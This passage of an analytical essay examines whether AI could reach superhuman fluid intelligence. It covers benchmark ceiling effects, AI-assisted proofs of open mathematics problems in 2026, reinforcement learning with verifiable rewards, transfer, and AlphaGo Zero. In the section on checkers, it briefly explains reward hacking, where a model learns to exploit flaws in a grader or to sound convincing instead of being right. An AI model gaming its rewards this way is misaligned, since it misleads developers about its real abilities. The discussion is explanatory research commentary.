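IQ tests have a similar limit because so few people reach very high scores. An IQ of 195 corresponds to about one person in eight billion, so a publisher would have to test everyone alive to find out which raw score matches it.

The questions are also limited to human levels of difficulty. Publishers choose questions that some people get right and others get wrong, since a question that nobody can answer doesn't help to rank people. The tests therefore leave out the much harder questions that a machine might be able to answer.

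A formula published by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960 shows how much this matters. In the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly depends only on the gap between the person's ability, *θ*, and the item's difficulty, *b*:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One unit above, it is 73%. Now take a test of 100 equally difficult items and two systems that are both far above them:

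| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability above item difficulty | 5 units | 8 units |
| Expected errors in 100 items | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a perfect score | 51% | 97% |

The two systems would tie about half the time. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test can't tell strong test-takers apart because they all score near the maximum. Yet the gap between the two systems is very large. On 100 items 6.5 units harder, A would get about 18 right and B about 82.

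A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help much. With 1,500 items, we could expect ten errors from A and half an error from B, but only if the answer key was almost perfect. If one entry in a hundred were wrong, each system would lose about 15 points. The Rasch model also assumes that errors disappear as ability rises, but a very able system might still misread a question now and then.

Top scores on some of the hardest benchmarks are now near the maximum. The leading models score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, and ASCII.jp reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When scores are this high, a difference of a point or two is very weak evidence of which model reasons better.

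### Harder tasks from a generator

The obvious remedy is harder items. People can't easily write puzzles that are too hard for people, but a program can generate them by starting from the answer. DRE-Bench generated grid puzzles this way. A program could also produce matrix puzzles with five, ten or twenty rules per row. Each test-taker's score would be the number of rules they can handle before accuracy falls to 50%. If people reached four and a machine reached twelve, the machine would be superhuman on that scale, and a better machine could still score higher.

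The easiest ways to make a task harder mostly add more to keep track of. A puzzle with twenty simple rules demands more memory and patience than one with four, but not necessarily better ideas. Multiplication is an extreme case, since a generator can make the numbers longer and longer, but a pocket calculator will still outperform everyone. Generators also use rules that someone put in, so developers can train models on those rules.

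### Head-to-head contests

In a contest, an opponent replaces the test item, so the test gets harder whenever the opponents improve. Chess ratings use nearly the same formula as the Rasch model. If the abilities in the example carried over to a game, system B would beat system A about 95% of the time, even though a test of 100 easy items could hardly distinguish them.

But a contest only ranks players against one another at that game. Chess programs beat every human player, but this doesn't show that they have superhuman fluid intelligence, because they play a familiar game with methods specific to it. A test of fluid intelligence would need a new game each time, and one that strong players don't simply draw.

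Alternatively, each side could set problems for the other. In 1535 two Italian mathematicians, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia, each set the other 30 problems. Fior had learned a secret method for one type of cubic equation from his teacher, and all his problems depended on it. Tartaglia worked out a method shortly before the deadline and solved them all. He won through fluid ability against an opponent who relied on crystallized ability. But if he had not found the method in time, Fior could have won with a single piece of stored knowledge. Two AI models could exploit each other's gaps in knowledge in the same way.

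### Speed of learning in an invented domain

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for measuring speed of learning because it gives a clear measure from the start, while testing finished performance requires continually adding benchmarks. Testers could invent a language, a branch of physics or a board game and count how many examples each learner needs to learn it.

This is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does, and it has the same limit on how far a machine can outperform people. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities and each example rules out half of those that remain. Even a perfect learner needs ten examples to identify the rule, because nine can separate only 512 possibilities. If a person needs 20, no machine can be more than twice as efficient. A richer domain would allow a larger gap, but people would take much longer to learn it. At $20 an hour, paying 50 people to study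 an invented science for 160 hours each would cost $160,000.

The testers would also have to make sure that the domain was really new. People invent things by altering what they know, so an invented language may be less new to a model that has read about hundreds of real ones than to a human learner. Counting examples can't solve this problem, which is the same one the preloaded system raised.

### Problems that nobody has solved

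An open problem has no known answer to recall, and it can be harder than anything the examiners could solve themselves, as long as they can check a solution. Mathematics suits this kind of test best, because a computer can check a proof.

AI produced several such solutions in the autumn of 2026. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

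Such a check has to show that the proof is of the right statement, as well as free of errors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is really the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the communities dealt with this within a day. They took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's main public library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. None of this required anyone to understand the argument,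 so the method should keep working even if the solver is far better than every examiner.

OpenAI's results cover many more problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

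In December, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. For example, when you spin a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that the five-page paper proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

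### Are these results superhuman?

The Riemann hypothesis has about as strong a reference group as possible, since mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

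But a person and a machine found the proof together. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose the directions to explore, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Few people could have guided the search so well. The result shows that the pair was superhuman on this problem. To say the same of Claude alone, we would have to know what it could do without him, or with an average mathematician in his place. The other results are better evidence of what models can do themselves, because OpenAI's model mostly worked from a single prompt and an internal Anthropic model found the argument for the counterexample.

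The comparison with people doesn't hold resources equal, since human mathematicians had far more years and the models had far more computing power. No group of people tried OpenAI's 4,000 problems under similar conditions, so we can't say whether 9% is high. Experts have failed for decades to solve some open problems, while others are open because few people have worked on them. A fair test would give the same new list of problems to a model and to teams of mathematicians, with a fixed budget for each.

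### Knowledge, search or new ideas?

All these solutions depended on a lot of knowledge. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and HeadTopics reports that the breakthrough on 15 November came from combining existing methods. A model trained on most of published mathematics can combine techniques that hardly any single person knows. Conrey's remark would make sense even if the model knew more than a good mathematician but reasoned no better.

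Still, knowing the techniques doesn't tell you which ones to combine. With 1,000 techniques there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and most of them are useless. Finding the useful ones takes either good judgement or a great many attempts.

AlphaEvolve, an earlier system that Tao worked with, is an example of the second approach. A language model writes many candidate solutions as code, and the system keeps the best 10% and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that it mostly rediscovered the best known answers to 67 problems and improved on some of them. The mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee told the newspaper that such a system is useful even if it is wrong eight times out of ten, because its answers are easy to check. When answers are easy to check, 500 weak copies can succeed even if most of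 their attempts fail.

The length of the Riemann proof, 17 million lines, is a poor guide to how much search went into it. The code builds directly only on Mathlib, so it must also prove any known theorem that Mathlib lacks, where a human author would just cite it. Conrey expects that simpler proofs exist. OpenAI's project looks more like search, at least in the choice of problems, since the company tried 4,000 and reported the 372 on which the model made progress. We could judge better if we knew the number of attempts per problem and the computing power they used.

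New ideas are the hardest to assess. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to the Hindustan Times report on his announcement, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. This suggests the main idea was his, but he also credits Claude with the crucial steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He doesn't yet fully understand those steps, and he based his account of them on a machine-written summary that he warned "might make zero sense". Nobody can say how original the steps are until someone understands them.

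The invariant subspace counterexample is probably the better place to look for a new idea, because it is only five pages long and experts can read it. Mathematicians had already built operators without invariant subspaces on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space, so the model had examples to learn from. But mathematicians had known about those examples for decades without finding one for Hilbert spaces. A short proof can still come from a long search, because readers see only the attempt that worked. If mathematicians can use the proof's idea to solve other problems, that would be a good sign that the idea is new, but it will take time to find out.

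Open problems have no maximum score, whereas the best systems have already reached the top of the scale on the ARC puzzles. But solving the famous open problems takes a great deal of knowledge, and the ARC puzzles require very little. Open problems are also available mainly in fields where answers are easy to check. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects recent models to do best in those fields and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. If he is right, success in mathematics would overstate how well the models reason elsewhere.

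### Plans to test invention

The ARC Prize Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to release the benchmark in the first quarter of 2027 and to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. In the foundation's view, the mathematics results of 2026 showed that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. That description fits OpenAI's long list better than it fits a five-page counterexample.

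The foundation will have to decide how to score an invention. If a program does the scoring, developers can generate similar tasks and let models search for whatever the program rewards. If people do it, they may fail to recognise an idea that is better than their own. The foundation will also need to define "new". A child who works out that 47 × 86 is the same as 86 × 47 has an idea that is new to her, though not to mathematics. A test of fluid intelligence should count an idea as new if it is new to the solver, but that is very hard to establish for a model trained on most of what people have written.

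## Could scaling current training methods reach superhuman fluid intelligence?

Whether AI models will soon be able to invent things depends partly on how far developers can push the training methods they already use. The optimistic argument is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. It has four premises:

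1. *Trainability.* RLVR makes a model better at reasoning through problems it has not seen.
2. *Transfer.* The improvement carries over to kinds of problem that the model did not practise.
3. *Supply.* Developers can keep adding what the method needs, which is computing power, varied tasks and automatic checkers.
4. *No human ceiling.* The reward comes from a checker and not from imitating people, so nothing holds the result at human level.

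If all four hold, enough training should produce a model that beats people at unfamiliar problems, provided the gains also don't shrink too quickly. A score that rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on will keep rising but never gain more than 20 points in total.

### How a model learns from checked answers

RLVR usually starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no practice of this kind. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the checker as a program that returns 1 if the model's final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training repeats four steps over many problems:

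1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, including its reasoning. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The checker marks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the answer with a stored one, and in programming it runs the code against tests.
3. The training algorithm works out how each attempt did compared with the others.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

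Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula that a widely used algorithm called GRPO applies in the third step. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its relative score is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. In this invented example, a model makes four attempts:

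| Attempt | What the model does | Answer | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 and tests each | 23 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Multiplies 3 × 5 × 7 and adds 2 | 107 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Forgets the condition about 7 | 8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Guesses | 17 | 0 | −0.58 |

After the update, the model is more likely to list candidates and test them, on this problem and perhaps on similar ones, even though nobody showed it that method. But the checker grades only the answer, so a lucky guess of 23 would have received the same reward.

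If all four attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, because none is better than average. This happens when problems are too easy or far too hard. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, only about 0.4% of groups of four attempts will include a success.

Test-time compute helps here. If letting the model write ten times as much raises its chance of success to 5%, about 19% of groups include a success, and training can start to reinforce whatever worked. Training also teaches the model to use the extra compute well, for example by checking its work or trying another approach.

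### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue and colleagues challenged the trainability premise by asking whether RLVR teaches a model anything or only makes it succeed more often at what it could already do. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a particular problem, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

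An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training makes the model look seven times as good on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the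 base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR draws on abilities the base model already has and doesn't extend them.

If that were always true, scaling up RLVR could never take a model beyond what its base model could do in many attempts. Later studies suggest that the result depends on which problems the model practises. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The base models learned from arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further practice on problems of that length raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the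 base model could only occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly ever solve. An answer counted only if every step was right, so guessing can't explain the gain.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports gains on more ordinary mathematics problems. Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though a few of these gains could be luck. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. The paper's second experiment is more convincing, because restricting training to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

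Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that the base models in the original study ended up ahead because forgetting hid the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare digits at first widened the range it could recognise, but it eventually began to forget the common ones. A classifier that started from random settings did not lose range in this way. In language models, they found that practice on a mix of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Practice on hard problems did more to extend the range of problems the models could solve, but the models forgot how to solve easier ones if training went on too long.

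*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found that most of the benefit of its modified training method came from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could sometimes solve, although it tested only one model family on two mathematics benchmarks. Forgetting how to solve such problems is a drawback of training, but it may be an engineering problem rather than a limit on what training can teach.

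Researchers also disagree about when reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models gain new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones, as when someone who can double a number and reverse its digits learns to do both in turn. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this works only if the model has already seen some compositions. When earlier training had included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts, but it achieved nothing when that training had included only the separate skills.

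Studies of the models' internals disagree too. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. Both could be right, since training could build some features and leave others unchanged.

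Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to any text, so in a sense it can already produce every solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all ten right is one in ten billion. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 35% of the time. It seems more natural to call this a new ability than greater reliability, because although the base model could sometimes do each step, sampling from it would almost never produce the whole solution.

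The evidence therefore supports a qualified version of the trainability premise. RLVR can extend what a model can do, but it works best on tasks just beyond what the model can already manage. That boundary can move, so Zhang and colleagues suggest re-testing the model regularly and training it on tasks that have just come within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

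### Does scaling only buy skill?

Chollet objects that adding data and computing power makes models more skilled, not more intelligent. Since OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test in late 2024, he has accepted that reasoning models are different. Chollet and colleagues now call the invention and scaling of written reasoning a profound upgrade, comparable to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

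They still see limits, and wrote in January 2026 that machines which adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". They also thought that engineering could close the gap in accuracy on the ARC grid puzzles, but that the gap in efficiency would take new ideas to close. By December a contest entry had passed 90% under tight limits on computing power, so either someone found those new ideas within the year or engineering was enough.

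The original objection still has some force, because Chollet's formula counts all the experience that goes into a skill, and RLVR uses a great deal of it. But a trained model can be a good learner, as GPT-6 Astra was on ARC-AGI-3. If its developers used training to give it a skill, that skill was at least partly the ability to work out unfamiliar games, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure. It therefore matters a great deal how many other kinds of problem that skill extends to.

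### How far does the training carry?

Most of the clear evidence for transfer is about closely related tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a collection of task environments for RLVR. After practice on some tasks in a domain, a model improved on others in the same domain, by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next, and then tested models on chains of three:

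| Model size (parameters) | After practice on single problems | After practice that included pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These gains are large, but a chain of three is much like a chain of two. *OMEGA* (2025) tested whether practising two mathematical skills separately would help models solve problems that needed both, or problems that called for a new strategy. Models often scored above 69% on the skills they had practised. Yet training did not improve their results on problems that combined common divisors with the roots of polynomials, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

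Transfer to other subjects is less predictable. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 open reasoning models that did well in mathematics and found that only some were also better in other domains. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still described the extent of transfer as actively debated, although it argues that the conflicting findings are compatible.

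The models in these experiments are much weaker than today's best, so their failures may be weak evidence about what larger models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributes it to reasoning models. That is consistent with either a skill that carries over widely or a steady expansion of training to more subjects, and it is hard to tell which because developers don't publish the list of tasks they train on. Some models that do well on the ARC grid puzzles do very badly on the ARC games, even though both require inferring hidden rules.

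Chollet and colleagues attribute this unevenness to what they call knowledge coverage. In their view, current systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the training text covers it well enough and a computer can verify the feedback the task gives. Outside that coverage, the models' reasoning soon fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested something similar with word problems that had the same arithmetic but different settings, such as a zoo and a school. The base model was trained on both long and short problems in one setting, but only on two-operation problems in the other. The researchers varied the number of these two-operation problems, then used reinforcement learning to give the model practice in both settings. When the second setting had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, the model's skill at longer problems did not transfer to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve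 problems of up to 20 operations in that setting.

This supports Chollet and colleagues, because some coverage was necessary. It also suggests a reply to them, because very simple examples were enough and the model didn't need to see the hard problems solved. Developers can't tell from this how much coverage a large model needs. In the experiment, 1% of the data was about 100 million words or word fragments. If the share matters, most specialist subjects probably fall short in a real training set, though many would qualify if the absolute amount matters instead.

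### Can developers keep supplying tasks and checkers?

Computing power seems the least doubtful of the three inputs, at least for the near future. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. METR says it isn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it learned more.

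Developers can easily create more tasks by combining old ones. A thousand problems make almost a million ordered pairs and almost a billion chains of three. But these combinations contain no ideas that weren't in the original thousand. To get more variety, some developers have one model propose problems for another to solve, and make the problems harder as the solver improves. Yang and colleagues warn that the proposed tasks can become repetitive or turn out unsolvable.

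Building good practice environments still takes a lot of human work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models.

Checkers are the hardest input to supply. Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no single right answer for a program to compare with. Nobody can write a short test for whether an essay is insightful, and a plan to reduce a country's unemployment might take ten years to evaluate. Yang and colleagues describe several substitutes:

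- People write a list of criteria, and a language model marks each answer against it.
- A separate model learns to predict which answers people would prefer.
- The model tries something in a real or simulated environment, and the result provides the reward.
- The training algorithm rewards the answer that most of the model's own attempts agree on.

Each of these extends RLVR to more tasks, but also gives the model something to exploit. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts, rewarding agreement would train it to give that answer every time. A model graded by a language model might learn to sound convincing instead of being right. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it tends to get worse with more training because the model has more opportunities to find flaws in the checker. Rewards from an environment are safer, since a persuasive argument can't change whether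 a bridge design collapses in a good simulation, but many important problems have no good simulation.

### How fast and how evenly is progress coming?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether developers can sustain this progress. METR concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

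Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. RLVR should work best on those tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about transfer to other tasks.

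METR is confident that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and Infobae reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of it came from using AI in the research. So the recent pace reflects better methods as well as the scaling of old ones. A developer who froze today's methods and only added computing power would probably progress more slowly.

OpenAI's agents are much better at some research tasks than others. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have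 changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due to better models alone.

The agents didn't do consistently better where answers are easier to check. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, even though software is usually easier to test automatically than a well-written message. This is slightly encouraging for the transfer premise, but the communication tasks may have been easier, and models also learn to write from human text and human ratings.

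In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same kind of company data to argue that AI does much worse on messy real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts based on benchmarks, but a weaker one to the scaling argument, since success on the longer tasks still more than doubled in seven months. But iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, and invention is the ability that proponents of the scaling argument most need to explain.

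### Learning from very little feedback

RLVR is also an inefficient way to learn. A model may write thousands of words and get back only a 1 or a 0. In information theory, a result with probability *p* carries an average of

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits of information. An attempt with a 50% chance of success therefore yields one bit, and an attempt with a 0.1% chance yields about 0.011 bits. A teacher who writes "you forgot the condition about 7" in the margin gives a pupil far more to work with.

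Models can learn more from each attempt if developers check the steps as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved the models' reasoning and reduced reward hacking. Pairing problems has a similar effect, because the model needs the correct answer to the first problem to solve the second. Developers pay for the training only once, and every copy of the model benefits. Inefficient training makes superhuman results more expensive but doesn't prevent them. The inefficiency matters most where attempts are slow or expensive, as in medicine.

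LeCun, one of the researchers who proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, has long argued for self-supervised learning because rewards provide so little feedback. In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest, so a few seconds of video can provide far more feedback than one reward. He wants systems to use this method to learn a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and to plan by predicting the results of their actions. On this view, a child learns that cups fall without collecting rewards for thousands of dropped cups, and text alone is a poor source of such knowledge.

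The usual reply to LeCun is that language models already learn mostly by self-supervision, in the form of next-word prediction, and that reinforcement learning only builds on the result. Language models can also construct world models when a task requires them, as Astra did when it wrote down the rules of the ARC games in symbols. However, rules for folding laundry would be much harder to write down than rules for a game on a small grid, so LeCun's argument is strongest for the physical world. For abstract problems, it may show that there is a more efficient way to reach superhuman reasoning, but not that current methods cannot reach it.

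### AlphaGo Zero and the human ceiling

Imitating people does not train a model to play better chess or write better proofs than they do, except by averaging out their mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not have this limit, because the checker will accept a correct answer even if no person could have found it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of a system surpassing people through this kind of training.

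Unlike the original AlphaGo, it learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

1. A neural network, with random settings at first, looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. Guided by these suggestions, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations per move and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
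3. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and the rules of Go determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winners more accurately.
5. The search starts again with the improved network, so it finds still better moves.

The search gives the network something better than itself to learn from, and the better network then makes the search stronger. After 40 days and 29 million games, the researchers compared the results with earlier versions on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess also uses:

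| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was slightly weaker than the program that had beaten the European champion. Search added 2,130 Elo points, a gap at which the weaker player would win about one game in 210,000. If fluid intelligence is the gain from thinking, which here means search, then nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over people came from fluid intelligence.

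The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The rules of Go determine the winner without error and take very little computation to apply. Self-play also matches the program against an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half its games and every game is informative. A language model that practises on a fixed list of problems learns less and less from them as it improves. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a random game has a winner. Random text almost never contains a proof, so language models have to start from human writing, which may leave them with habits that are hard to train away, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

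AlphaGo Zero's training was also sample-inefficient. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, less than 1% of the number AlphaGo Zero played in training. But AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any person, which is the main reason not to assume that poor sample efficiency limits how capable a system can become.

Human ability can still limit a model if people, or models trained on their judgements, provide the rewards. A judge who can't tell a brilliant economic policy from a good one can't train a model to prefer the brilliant one. The choice of tasks can also limit the model if developers use only problems that people have already solved. Once the model solves them all, every attempt earns the same reward and the learning stops. Formal mathematics avoids both problems because a computer can check a proof of something nobody has proved before. The results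 of 2026 show that AI can go beyond what people had managed in that field. The claim that there is no human ceiling is well supported in fields with such a checker.

### Why transfer is the weakest premise

The transfer premise has the least support, and the other premises depend on it. If practice in mathematics and programming made a model better at reasoning about everything, developers would hardly need checkers for other fields. If it helps only with similar problems, they need tasks and a reliable checker for every field. The model might then become superhuman in one field after another without being good at anything it had not practised. That would be extremely useful, but it would fit Chollet's description of buying skill.

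So far, practice carries over to longer problems and to new settings that the model knows a little about, but controlled studies have not shown that it reliably carries over to problems that need a different strategy. The best models may do much better. To find out, a developer could keep whole families of problems out of training, then increase the amount of RLVR in stages and test the model on those families at each stage. The scaling argument would be much stronger if performance on them kept rising along with performance on the practised tasks. If it levelled off early, more computing power would mostly make models better at the kinds of problems they had practised.
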